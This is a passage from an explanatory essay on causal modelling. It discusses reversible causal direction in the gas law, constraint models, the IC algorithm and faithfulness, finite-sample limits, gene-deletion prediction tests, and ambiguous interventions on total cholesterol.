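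Hausman and his co-authors also tried a diagram with every arrow that is active at some setting, but it doesn't show which arrows are active at which setting. Unlocking the piston would have to switch off three arrows (from the lock to volume, and from volume and temperature to pressure) and switch on three others (from the weight to pressure, and from pressure and temperature to volume). An ordinary intervention only removes arrows into the variable that someone sets. Unlocking also differs from breaking a mechanism, as when someone overstretches a spring, because locking the piston again restores the earlier relations.

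Adding conditions to the equations gives the right values at every setting, but it can still give the wrong result for an intervention. The equation for pressure becomes kT/V if the piston is locked and the load otherwise. The equation for volume becomes the volume set by the lock if the piston is locked and kT/P otherwise. Suppose that, at 300 K, someone grips the free piston and holds it at 12.5 litres. Under do(x), only the equation for volume changes, so the pressure should stay at 100 kPa, but it is actually 200 kPa.

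The device also causes trouble for anyone trying to infer causes from recorded data. Suppose half the entries in a log come from the piston locked at 24.9 litres and half from the free piston under 100 kPa, with the bath sometimes at 300 K and sometimes at 330 K. The averages are:

| Temperature | Average pressure | Average volume |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 100 kPa | 24.9 litres |
| 330 K | 105 kPa | 26.2 litres |

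Heating seems to raise both pressure and volume by 5%, but it doesn't do this in either set-up. Hausman and colleagues conclude that a method that uses the correlations will find one of the two diagrams if the piston is nearly always locked or nearly always free, but otherwise can't determine the causal relations. A researcher who had recorded whether the piston was locked could split the log on that basis and analyse the parts separately, but would first have to suspect that the lock can reverse an arrow. The exactness of the law is another obstacle. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some variables are exact functions of others, there is generally no diagram that satisfies both the Markov condition and stability.

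### Fixing the piston and letting it go

One response is to treat the locked and free cylinders as two systems, each with its own diagram. Hausman and his co-authors don't object to this, and it is enough for an engineer who knows the pin is in. But if a timer locked or unlocked the cylinder every hour, it would affect the pressure, and neither diagram could represent how.

Weinberger later found a single diagram for both by including time. The diagrams so far describe values after the gas has settled. If someone suddenly heats the free cylinder from 300 K to 330 K, the pressure rises to 110 kPa before the piston moves. The gas then pushes up harder than the load pushes down, so the piston accelerates upwards. The volume grows and the pressure falls until the piston comes to rest with the gas at 100 kPa and 27.4 litres. While the piston is moving, the variables form a feedback loop, in which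 volume affects pressure, pressure affects the piston's acceleration, and acceleration affects the volume a moment later. Giving each variable a separate point for each moment removes the loop from the diagram.

Both earlier diagrams follow from this dynamic one. Holding the piston still makes its velocity and acceleration zero and breaks the feedback, which gives the diagram for the locked cylinder. Letting the piston come to rest by itself gives the diagram for the free cylinder. Weinberger calls this action "letting go" and treats it as the counterpart of setting a variable.

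This was a reply to Denver Dash, who had argued in 2003 that diagrams like the one for the free piston are unreliable. Dash and Marek Druzdzel had proposed that setting a variable in a correct causal diagram should at most remove the arrows into it. The free-piston diagram fails this requirement, because inserting a pin to hold the volume removes the arrows into volume but also adds arrows from volume and temperature to pressure. Inserting the pin seems to meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention, since it affects the pressure only through the volume. Dash's argument matters in practice because methods that infer causal diagrams from data taken after a system has settled would find diagrams of this kind.

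Weinberger answers that the locked-piston diagram also fails when someone removes the pin. Only the free-piston diagram is blamed, because causal diagrams have a formal operation for fixing a variable, do(x), but none for releasing one. This is a fair reply to the claim that only one of the diagrams is correct. Still, people who use causal diagrams expect to be able to apply do(x) to any variable, and the free-piston diagram doesn't show that volume is an exception. Weinberger accepts that this is a practical limitation and recommends using the dynamic diagram to find out which variables should not be set this way.

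It is also unclear whether pressure causes volume even when the piston is free. Adding weight to the piston raises the pressure of the gas only by compressing it, so the volume changes first. Weinberger concedes that no physical action here indisputably counts as setting the pressure, and relies instead on the values at which pressure and volume settle. The load alone determines the settled pressure, while the settled volume also depends on the temperature. This shows that pressure comes before volume in Simon's ordering, but it is less clear that pressure causes volume, since the load might cause both. The settled pressure always equals the load, so no record of settled values could distinguish these possibilities.

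### Models with constraints

Another approach keeps the gas law as it is, without choosing in advance which variable is the effect. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) represents a system as a list of constraints and specifies which interventions leave each one in force. For example, the constraint that supply equals demand holds unless someone fixes the price, while the gas law holds under every intervention.

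The model with constraints has its clearest advantage when someone tries to set both the pressure and the temperature of a gas in a fixed volume. An ordinary structural model would need two copies of the gas law, one with pressure as the effect and one with temperature as the effect. Setting both variables would replace both copies, so the model would allow a pressure of 100 kPa at 330 K in 24.9 litres, which is impossible. In the model with constraints, this intervention has no solution.

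Blom and colleagues' main result concerns a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to another molecule, forms a complex with it and then releases a product. The concentrations at which the reaction settles can depend on how much enzyme and complex there was at the start. Structural equations for the settled state leave out these starting amounts and so have several solutions. Blom and colleagues proved that no ordinary structural model of the four concentrations can fully describe how the reaction settles under every intervention. Their own model can, because it adds a constraint that enzyme is conserved, which applies unless someone sets the concentration of the enzyme or the complex. However, these models have no diagram as easy to read as an ordinary causal diagram.

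*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) deals mainly with relations that aren't causal, such as the one between a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The paper adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. One of its examples is a point on a plane, which has horizontal and vertical coordinates, a distance from the origin and an angle. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, and someone sets the horizontal coordinate to 6. The point moves to (6, 4) if the vertical coordinate keeps its value, and to (6, 8) if the angle does. If the distance keeps its value, there is no solution, because no point 5 units from the origin has a horizontal coordinate of 6.

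The same operation would work for the cylinder, although Beckers and colleagues don't discuss it. Suppose temperature, pressure and volume each keep their current values unless something changes them, and the gas law is a constraint. Heating the gas to 330 K then raises the pressure by 10% if the pressure is disconnected, as in the locked cylinder, or the volume by 10% if the volume is disconnected, as in the free one. If neither is disconnected, the equations have no solution.

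All this suggests that "set the volume" or "set the temperature" can be an incomplete description of an experiment. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows this with a bathtub that has its tap running and its drain open. Once the water level is steady, three equations hold: outflow equals inflow, outflow is proportional to the drain's area times the square root of the pressure at the drain, and pressure is proportional to depth. By Simon's method, inflow determines outflow, outflow and the drain's area determine pressure, and pressure determines depth. In convenient units, an inflow of 2 gives an outflow of 2, a pressure of 4 and a depth of 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1:

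| How someone sets the depth to 1 | Outflow | Pressure at the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down to that height and let it overflow | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outlet | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at that height, completely full | 2 | 4 |

Each method replaces a different equation, so do(depth = 1) has no single meaning. Cutting the tub also reverses the order, so that depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Mooij therefore draws diagrams with points for equations as well as variables, and requires us to state which equation an intervention replaces. A single diagram of both the ordinary tub and the overflowing one puts outflow, pressure and depth in one cluster with no order among them. By the same reasoning, one diagram could cover every setting of the elusive cylinder's lock, but it would have no arrow between pressure and volume.

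Pearl has objected that constraints of this kind need no special place in the theory, because a more detailed model would contain only directed mechanisms. Kalinin accepts that the more detailed model exists and says it consists of the equations for how the system changes over time. On this view, the gas law describes the values at which the system settles. This is close to Weinberger's position, and it seems a good reason to use the dynamic model when one is available. A researcher who has only the settled values may be able to learn only the constraint.

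### A flagpole and its shadow

An exact formula can work in both directions even when the causal direction of the system it describes is fixed. The length of a flagpole's shadow on level ground is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. When the sun is at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. A surveyor can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length.

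Extending the 10-metre pole to 12 metres lengthens its shadow from 10 metres to 12. But if someone instead points a floodlight at the last two metres of the original shadow, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres and the pole is still 10 metres tall. The formula no longer holds, because the floodlight has overridden the mechanism that the formula describes. The gas law, by contrast, still holds after someone pushes the piston down, because the pressure changes. Kalinin proposes using this difference as a test, in which an experimenter sets the supposed effect and checks whether the supposed cause adjusts to keep the relation true.

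Philosophers usually credit the example to Sylvain Bromberger, who raised it in the 1960s as a problem for Carl Hempel's theory of explanation. Hempel held that explaining a fact means deducing it from laws and other facts. The pole's height can be deduced from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

Simon's method gives the expected direction. The builder determines the pole's height, the time of day determines the sun's angle, and the height and angle together determine the shadow's length. Someone could reverse the order by fitting a telescopic pole with a motor that extends it until its shadow reaches a mark on the ground. The position of the mark would then determine the height. But this requires a new mechanism, a sensor and a motor, through which the shadow affects the pole's height. Pulling the pin out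 of the cylinder requires no new mechanism, because the gas and the piston already push on each other.

A deterministic relation can therefore "hold both ways" in two senses. The first is that each variable can be calculated from the other, which is true of both the gas and the flagpole and doesn't show what causes what. The second is that each variable responds when someone sets the other, which is true only of the gas and requires two different set-ups. Kalinin similarly points out that an engineer can solve F = ma for the force that will produce a desired acceleration, but the acceleration still doesn't cause the force.

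### Russell's argument against causes

In his 1912 lecture *On the Notion of Cause*, Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He argued that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy contain no causes and effects, only formulas that relate quantities. These formulas work both forwards and backwards in time. An astronomer who knows the planets' current positions and velocities can calculate where they were a century ago as well as where they will be in a century.

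The gas law partly supports Russell, because it has no causal direction and rearranging it does not give it one. Interventionists such as Pearl and Woodward can accept this and still reject the conclusion that science has no use for causes. They reply that causal direction belongs to a law together with a set-up in which something outside the system fixes some of the quantities. An engineer who asks whether a tank will burst if it gets hot needs to know that its walls hold the volume fixed, because the gas law alone allows the pressure, the volume or both to rise.

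Pearl adds that causes would disappear from a model of the entire universe, because nothing would be left outside to intervene. Russell's example of astronomy is close to this case, since nobody can move a planet. Most scientific research is on smaller systems, with an experimenter or an environment outside them.

This reply explains why causal claims are useful even if the basic laws have no direction, but it doesn't fully explain where causal direction comes from. It is a causal fact that a pin holds a piston, and that pushing a piston changes the pressure afterwards and not beforehand. The laws governing the gas molecules would allow the same motions in reverse. Many philosophers trace the difference between past and future to the growth of entropy, roughly the tendency of energy and matter to spread out, but they disagree about whether this fully explains the direction of causation.

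## Colds, hay fever and sneezing: finding direction from observation alone

Researchers can sometimes set a variable, as when they suppress a protein or push down a piston, but often they have only a record of the values that variables took by themselves. Around 1990, two groups, Pearl and Verma at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that such a record can sometimes reveal causal direction. Their methods cannot determine direction from two variables alone, but adding a third or fourth can make it possible.

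Pearl and Verma's example has four: whether someone has a cold, has hay fever, is sneezing, and is wiping their nose. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 people:

| Cold | Hay fever | People | People sneezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 18 |
| Yes | No | 80 | 64 |
| No | Yes | 180 | 144 |
| No | No | 720 | 72 |

Suppose that 90% of the people who are sneezing wipe their noses and 10% of the others do, whether or not they have a cold or hay fever. (In reality a cold makes the nose run even without sneezing, which the example ignores.)

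All the independences in these figures follow from two facts. First, colds and hay fever are independent, since 10% of people have a cold whether or not they have hay fever. Second, given sneezing, nose-wiping is independent of both illnesses. Overall, 76% of people with a cold wipe their noses, compared with 29% of people without one, but there is no difference among people who are sneezing, or among people who aren't.

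### The inductive causation algorithm

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, set out a three-step procedure, later known as the inductive causation (IC) algorithm. It uses only independences, so it would work equally well on four unlabelled columns of yes/no data. It is easiest to follow if there are no hidden common causes.

The first step finds which variables are directly connected. For each pair, the algorithm looks for a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the two independent when held fixed. If no such set exists, it draws a link between them without a direction.

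| Pair | What makes them independent | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and hay fever | Nothing needed | No |
| Cold and nose-wiping | Holding sneezing fixed | No |
| Hay fever and nose-wiping | Holding sneezing fixed | No |
| Cold and sneezing | No set does | Yes |
| Hay fever and sneezing | No set does | Yes |
| Sneezing and nose-wiping | No set does | Yes |

This works because two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent no matter which other variables we hold fixed. If no arrow joins them, holding their direct causes fixed makes them independent.

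The second step looks for common effects. Colds and hay fever have no link, but both have a link to sneezing. Colds and hay fever are independent before sneezing is held fixed, which rules out sneezing as the middle of a chain or a common cause, since either would make them dependent. Sneezing must therefore be their common effect, so the algorithm points both arrows at it. The table of people confirms this. Among those sneezing, 11% of people with hay fever have a cold, compared with 47% of people without it, because hay fever already explains the sneezing.

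Colds and nose-wiping also share sneezing as a neighbour, but they are independent only when we condition on sneezing. Sneezing is therefore not their common effect, so the algorithm adds no arrowheads here.

The third step directs any remaining link if one of its two directions would contradict the earlier results or create a loop. Only the link between sneezing and nose-wiping remains. An arrow from nose-wiping to sneezing would make sneezing a common effect of colds and nose-wiping, which the second step ruled out. The arrow must therefore run from sneezing to nose-wiping, which completes the diagram.

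### Hidden causes

Real data rarely include every common cause. If some may be missing, the arrowhead at sneezing shows only that sneezing doesn't cause colds. Colds may cause sneezing, or something unmeasured, such as a damp bedroom, may cause both.

The arrow from sneezing to nose-wiping is more secure. Suppose a hidden irritant made people sneeze and wipe their noses, but sneezing had no effect on wiping. Sneezing would then be a common effect of colds and the irritant, and people with colds would wipe their noses no more often than anyone else. The figures of 76% and 29% rule this out. If sneezing did cause wiping but the irritant also affected both, people sneezing without a cold would be more likely to have been exposed to the irritant, and so more likely to wipe their noses, than people sneezing with a cold. But 90% of both groups wipe their noses.

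The data thus rule out a hidden common cause of sneezing and nose-wiping, unless some influences cancel exactly. The effect of sneezing can therefore be calculated from observation, because P(wiping | do(sneezing)) equals P(wiping | sneezing), which is 0.9. If someone made people sneeze with pepper, and the pepper did nothing else to their noses, 90% of them would wipe their noses.

Sometimes the algorithm can detect a hidden common cause. Suppose ice cream sales and drownings rise together because of hot weather, which nobody has recorded. The price of ice cream affects sales but is independent of drownings, and the number of lifeguards affects drownings but is independent of sales. Because price is independent of drownings, the second step puts an arrowhead at the sales end of the link between sales and drownings. It puts another at the drownings end because the number of lifeguards is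 independent of sales. The two arrowheads mean that neither sales nor drownings causes the other and something hidden causes both.

### Minimality and stability

Other diagrams can reproduce the figures for colds and sneezing. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of the four variables can reproduce any figures, because it implies no independences. Pearl and Verma used two principles to choose between diagrams.

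Minimality is a form of Occam's razor that rejects any diagram if a less expressive one also fits the data. One diagram is more expressive than another if it can produce every set of probabilities that the other can, and some that the other can't. The diagram with all six arrows is more expressive than the three-arrow diagram that the algorithm found, so minimality rejects it. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) notes that the usual justification is that the less expressive diagram is easier to falsify. The three-arrow diagram would have failed if colds and hay fever had turned out to be dependent, whereas the six-arrow diagram would have survived any result.

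Stability, also called faithfulness, is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal diagram rather than from a numerical coincidence. For example, hay fever might protect people from colds, perhaps by keeping them indoors, while a hidden factor made both illnesses more common. If the two influences balanced exactly, colds and hay fever would be independent despite being causally connected. This independence would be unstable because a slight change in the strength of either influence would destroy it.

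Pearl compares minimality and stability to judging a photograph of a chair. The photograph might show one chair, or two chairs with one exactly behind the other. The theory that there are "one or two chairs" fits more photographs, so minimality favours the one-chair theory. Stability rules out two chairs because a small movement of the camera would reveal the second.

If stability holds and there are no hidden causes, all the minimal diagrams that fit the data are equivalent to the true one. Without stability, a minimal diagram that fits the data can be wrong.

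### A second influence in place of an experiment

Verma and Pearl used minimality to define causes without mentioning time or intervention. A variable c is a genuine cause of e if c causes e in every minimal model that fits the data, including models with hidden variables. It is a potential cause of e if c causes e in at least one of these models and e causes c in none. In the example, sneezing is a genuine cause of nose-wiping, while colds and hay fever are only potential causes of sneezing.

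These definitions let us infer causation from statistics by reasoning much as we would in an ordinary experiment. To find out whether sneezing causes colds, an experimenter would make some people sneeze and see whether they caught more colds. Hay fever already makes people sneeze, independently of whether they have colds. If sneezing caused colds, people with hay fever would have more of them. They don't, so we can conclude that sneezing doesn't cause colds, just as we can conclude that a barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather if we push it and the weather stays the same.

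The next question is whether sneezing causes nose-wiping. Colds change how much people sneeze, and nose-wiping changes with sneezing. Colds and nose-wiping are independent given sneezing, so colds don't affect nose-wiping by another route, as Woodward's second condition requires of an intervention. These facts alone would still allow nose-wiping to cause sneezing and sneezing to cause colds. The example therefore needs hay fever as a fourth variable, which rules out this possibility by showing that sneezing doesn't cause colds.

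A coin toss has one advantage over hay fever, because we already know that nothing about the patients affects the coin. The case for treating hay fever like a coin toss depends on the independences and the assumption that they aren't coincidences.

### Which arrows stay undecided

The data in the example single out one diagram if there are no hidden causes, but usually several diagrams imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl proved that two diagrams imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links and the same unshielded common effects. A common effect is unshielded if there is no arrow between its two causes, so sneezing is unshielded as long as neither colds nor hay fever causes the other.

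One half of the proof, which resembles the algorithm, shows that the independences alone determine which variables are linked and which unshielded variables are common effects. Diagrams that imply the same independences must therefore agree on both. The other half shows that if two diagrams agree on both, every path that transmits dependence in one has a counterpart in the other.

With three variables, the 25 possible diagrams fall into 11 groups of equivalent ones:

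| Diagrams | Number of groups | Diagrams in each group | Arrows that the data can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 1 | None to direct |
| One arrow | 3 | 2 | None |
| Chain or common cause | 3 | 3 | None |
| Common effect of two unlinked variables | 3 | 1 | Both |
| Three arrows | 1 | 6 | None |

With three variables, the data can direct the arrows only when the diagram has an unshielded common effect. Two variables can't form one, so x → y and y → x are always equivalent. P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y) are two ways of writing the same joint probability. Methods that use the shape of a relation as well as its independences can sometimes tell the two diagrams apart.

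When data don't settle the direction of an arrow, they may not settle the size of an effect either. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in which three normally distributed variables form the chain x → y → w. Suppose y rises by 0.5 for each unit of x, and w rises by 0.8 for each unit of y. Raising x by one unit then raises w by 0.4. But the same data also fit x ← y → w and x ← y ← w, and in both, setting x has no effect on w. An analyst who knows only the independences can therefore say only that the effect is either 0.4 or zero.

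Hidden causes make the problem worse. A diagram with hidden variables can restrict the observed probabilities in ways other than conditional independence, for example by requiring some combination of them to stay below a limit. Ansanelli and colleagues counted the groups of diagrams that observational data could in principle distinguish if the order of the measured variables were already known. With three measured variables there are 15 such groups, and conditional independences single out ten of them. With four, they single out fewer than 10%. The IC algorithm uses only conditional independences, so it misses much of what one could learn from the data about hidden causes.

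### No causes in, no causes out

In the chapter "No Causes In, No Causes Out" of her 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that probabilities can never yield a causal conclusion without some causal premise.

Defenders of the IC algorithm can accept this, because the algorithm does rely on causal assumptions. The Markov condition and stability are both claims about how causes produce probabilities, and neither can be read off a table of frequencies. Pearl's later view that causal claims always rest on some untestable causal assumption is very close to Cartwright's, and in a footnote he applies it to causal discovery too, since that depends on stability. He calls stability a "problem-independent" assumption, meaning that a researcher can adopt it without knowing anything about colds or sneezing. So Cartwright's slogan is right, but the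 causal assumptions the algorithm needs are much more general than the conclusions it reaches.

Whether to believe such a general premise in a particular case is a harder question. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, report that four variables can have 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, of which causal diagrams can exactly represent fewer than 1,000. One reason they give for expecting real data to fit one of these few patterns is that diagrams, unlike most of the other patterns, come with an account of how a mechanism could have generated the data. They add that statisticians already rely on something like stability when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero, since they are treating a conditional independence as a sign that there is no effect.

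Cartwright's dispute with Glymour over this premise centred on a real experiment. In Texas and Georgia, officials gave randomly selected ex-prisoners monthly payments for six months through the state unemployment commissions. A year later, recipients were no less likely to have been rearrested than those who hadn't been paid. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They supposed that the payments discouraged work and that unemployment led to crime, so the money must also have had a benefit that exactly offset this harm. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned in protest from the committee overseeing the experiment.

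Stability favours Zeisel's simpler explanation that the payments did nothing. Cartwright objected that a general preference for fewer causal connections can't settle whether unemployment leads to crime, which is an empirical question. In her view, simplicity is no guide to truth because "nature is complex through and through".

In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour (1999) replies that inquiry would be hopeless if researchers took the possibility of exact cancellation seriously everywhere. In almost any social experiment, the treated group differs from the other group in some way besides the treatment. If researchers always had to allow that this difference might be offsetting the treatment's effect, no trial could show that a treatment doesn't work. Glymour also thinks a study that found the main causes of something but missed the small ones would be a triumph.

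This is a good reply to the idea that cancellation is common by chance, but it is less convincing when there is a reason to expect cancellation. A thermostat, for example, makes the furnace burn more fuel when the weather turns cold, and a very good one keeps the indoor temperature independent of the weather. The IC algorithm would find no link between the weather and the indoor temperature, even though cold weather cools the house, because the furnace offsets the effect. The thermostat is designed to produce this cancellation, so it is not a coincidence. Living cells and bodies also regulate themselves, and the assumption of stability is least safe for such systems. The assumption also fails when some variables are exact functions of others.

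The statistician Philip Dawid raised another objection in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010). "DAG" stands for "directed acyclic graph", the technical name for a causal diagram. Such a diagram can be read as only a compact list of independences, in which case the arrow from sneezing to nose-wiping in every suitable diagram reflects only how the list must be drawn. To conclude that making people sneeze would make them wipe their noses, we need a further premise that connects independences in undisturbed data with what happens when somebody intervenes.

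Pearl's assumption that setting one variable leaves the other equations unchanged is such a premise. Dawid accepts that premises like this can be true, but he wants researchers to state them separately and defend them, for instance by adding a variable to the diagram that records whether anyone intervened. This demand seems reasonable and applies to everything the IC algorithm produces.

### Errors in finite samples

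The argument so far has used exact probabilities, but researchers have only samples. They can show that a correlation is close to zero, but they can't show that it is exactly zero.

The work of Robins and colleagues is especially telling because Spirtes and Scheines, two of the method's inventors, were among the authors. One of its examples concerns smoking, x, and later disease, y, with an unmeasured common cause, z. All three variables have a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of z raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8, while each unit of smoking raises disease by 0.72. The correlation between smoking and disease is then

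0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0,

even though smoking is harmful. Stability rules this case out. But suppose that the effect of smoking is 0.73. The correlation is now 0.01, so stability holds, yet a study of 1,000 people could not tell 0.01 from zero. It would probably report that smoking doesn't cause disease. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 40,000 people. If the effect were 0.721, it would take about four million.

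However large the sample, a close enough cancellation could still mislead researchers. Statisticians express this by distinguishing pointwise from uniform consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if its probability of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true system is. It is uniformly consistent if researchers can also calculate in advance how large a sample will keep that probability below a chosen level, such as 5%, for every possible system. Robins and colleagues proved that, when hidden common causes are possible, tests for causal effects can be pointwise consistent under the Markov condition and stability but can't be uniformly consistent. This holds for all tests, including Bayesian ones, and it holds in the smoking example even though the order of events is known.

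One response is to strengthen the stability assumption, as Zhang and Spirtes (2003) did in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. They proposed versions that exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones. One version requires every dependence that the diagram implies to exceed some minimum size. They showed that the usual algorithms, in some cases with modifications, are then uniformly consistent even when the time order is unknown. A later paper, *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects*, gets a similar guarantee from an assumption only about triangles, sets of three variables with a link between each pair.

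Strengthened stability is a much riskier assumption than the ordinary kind. The standard defence of ordinary stability is that exact cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the arrows vary continuously. Near-cancellations have no such defence, and Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, showed that they are very common. The researchers generated random diagrams, 10,000 for each setting, with the strength of each arrow drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. They then counted how many diagrams had at least one dependence below a given threshold. For diagrams with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the results were:

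| Threshold for the correlation | Approximate sample needed to detect it | Share of diagrams with a weaker dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 4 million | About 70% |

The sample sizes are rough calculations for a single correlation. The shares are so high because something can go wrong with any of 11,520 correlations. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed. The shares rise further with more variables or more arrows.

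One partial answer is that the strengths of causes may not be spread evenly over a range that includes zero. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows, near-violations became much less common in tree-shaped diagrams, where only one path connects any two variables. Excluding weak arrows made almost no difference in dense diagrams, because strong influences along the many paths can still cancel each other out.

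Knowing the order of the variables also helps. With three variables and no hidden causes, the researcher then needs only one check for each possible arrow, and cancellation along other paths no longer matters. A single missed dependence may remove only one link and misdirect a few nearby arrows, without ruining the rest of the diagram.

Some methods also rely on a weaker assumption than stability. Ni describes one that considers the possible orderings of the variables, draws the arrows that the data require under each ordering, and keeps the diagram with the fewest arrows. This can work in some cases where stability fails, though it still relies on a finite sample to determine which arrows are required.

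Large systems are also a practical problem, because with 20 variables, checking every pair against every possible set of the others would take about 50 million tests. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, reduces the number by starting with all possible links and removing as many as it can using small sets. Small sets also leave more data in each group, since holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed divides a sample into as many as 1,024 groups.

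### Predicting the effects of deleting yeast genes

Proofs and simulations can't show how often these methods succeed on real data. In the 1990s, the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that the methods had not succeeded at all. In *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999), they call claims to have automated the step from association to causation "premature at best". They say that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size and that the examples used to promote the algorithms suggest failure.

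Glymour replies in the same volume of *Synthese* that researchers had applied the methods successfully in biology, economics, education, geology and space physics. But an application can be useful without testing causal direction. Glymour reports that his group's 1987 book contained only one independently confirmed result. The group had used their program to work out, from the answers to a well-known questionnaire, the order in which the interviewers asked several of the questions. "Perhaps we were lucky," he writes. Freedman and Humphreys therefore had good reason at the time to ask for better evidence.

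*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) reports a much stronger test, using existing measurements of gene activity in baker's yeast. The observational data were the activity levels of 5,361 genes in each of 63 cultures of ordinary yeast. The experimental data came from 234 strains, each with a different gene deleted. The aim was to predict from the observational data alone which deletions would have the largest effects on which other genes.

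Their method, IDA, first uses the independences to find a group of equivalent diagrams. For each diagram, it estimates how much gene y would change if someone changed gene x, holding fixed the genes that the diagram shows as direct causes of x. Different diagrams can give different answers, so the result is a list of possible effects. In Ni's chain, for example, the possible effects of y on w are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, since w causes y in one of the three diagrams. The smallest effect on the list, ignoring sign, is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. A pair of genes gets a high score only if x has a large effect on y in every diagram in the group.

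The deletion strains provided 234 × 5,360, or about 1.25 million, measured effects. Maathuis and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was among the largest 10% of these. Of the top 50 predictions, the results were:

| Method | Correct predictions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic-net | 8 |
| Random guessing | About 5 |

Lasso and Elastic-net are regression methods that select the variables most useful for predicting another variable. They don't separate causes from effects, and a good predictor of a gene's activity may well be one of its effects. IDA's advantage over them is therefore evidence that the causal part of the analysis helped.

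The result is impressive for a system with 85 times as many variables as cultures. It is also a limited kind of success. Fifty predictions are a tiny fraction of 1.25 million, and a third of them were wrong. The test also didn't check whether IDA had found the right diagram. This may be why the method did so well despite the near-violations of stability that Uhler and colleagues found to be so common, since picking out a few very strong effects is less demanding than getting every arrow right. (Peter Bühlmann was an author of both papers.)

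A second test used simulated gene networks from a public competition. In five networks of ten genes each, IDA's top ten predictions included 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2 correct ones, while guessing would give about one per network. Lasso's top ten included 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2. IDA clearly did better than Lasso on three networks and matched it on the other two. Maathuis and colleagues recommend using such predictions to decide which experiments to do first, but say that they can never replace the experiments.

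Much larger tests have since become possible, because biologists can now suppress individual genes in many thousands of human cells and measure each cell separately. CausalBench, a benchmark that Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, uses more than 200,000 such measurements. It scores a predicted arrow from gene A to gene B partly by comparing B's activity in cells where A was suppressed with its activity in untreated cells. Existing methods that used interventional data did not outperform those that used only observational data, although they had done so on simulated data. The most likely explanation is that current methods use experimental data poorly, since such data can settle directions that observational data leave open. Many methods also scaled poorly to the number of genes.

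## Total cholesterol: variables fixed exactly by other variables

Total cholesterol is the sum of the cholesterol carried by several kinds of particle in the blood, chiefly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Heart disease tends to be more common in people with high LDL and less common in people with high HDL. Raising the total by ten units through LDL is therefore a different intervention from raising it by ten units through HDL, and the two may affect the heart differently.

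*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts the confusion that arose when researchers assigned patients to different diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Raising the total reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total, so total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

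### Ambiguous interventions

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous if the value that someone sets leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They illustrate this with invented figures in which HDL and LDL are independent and each is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
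|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Of the people whose total cholesterol is medium, 61% have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. That is the right figure for an insurer who knows only a customer's total. But if someone sets the total to medium, the probability of heart disease is 80% if they do it with high LDL and 10% if they do it with high HDL. The rate in the whole population is 48%, so setting the total to medium could raise or lower the risk.

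Spirtes and Scheines consider several answers to the question of what setting total cholesterol to medium would do. An analyst could report both possible results, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching a medium total, or say "can't tell". Reporting only one of the results would be misleading, but a randomised trial of a single drug would give only one. Its data would not show that another drug, bringing patients to the same total, might have the opposite effect.

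*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that perhaps no causal diagram of total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate. An arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease implies that changing the total has a single effect on heart disease, when there are several. An arrow from heart disease to total cholesterol implies that changing the total never affects heart disease, and a diagram with neither arrow doesn't explain why the two are correlated.

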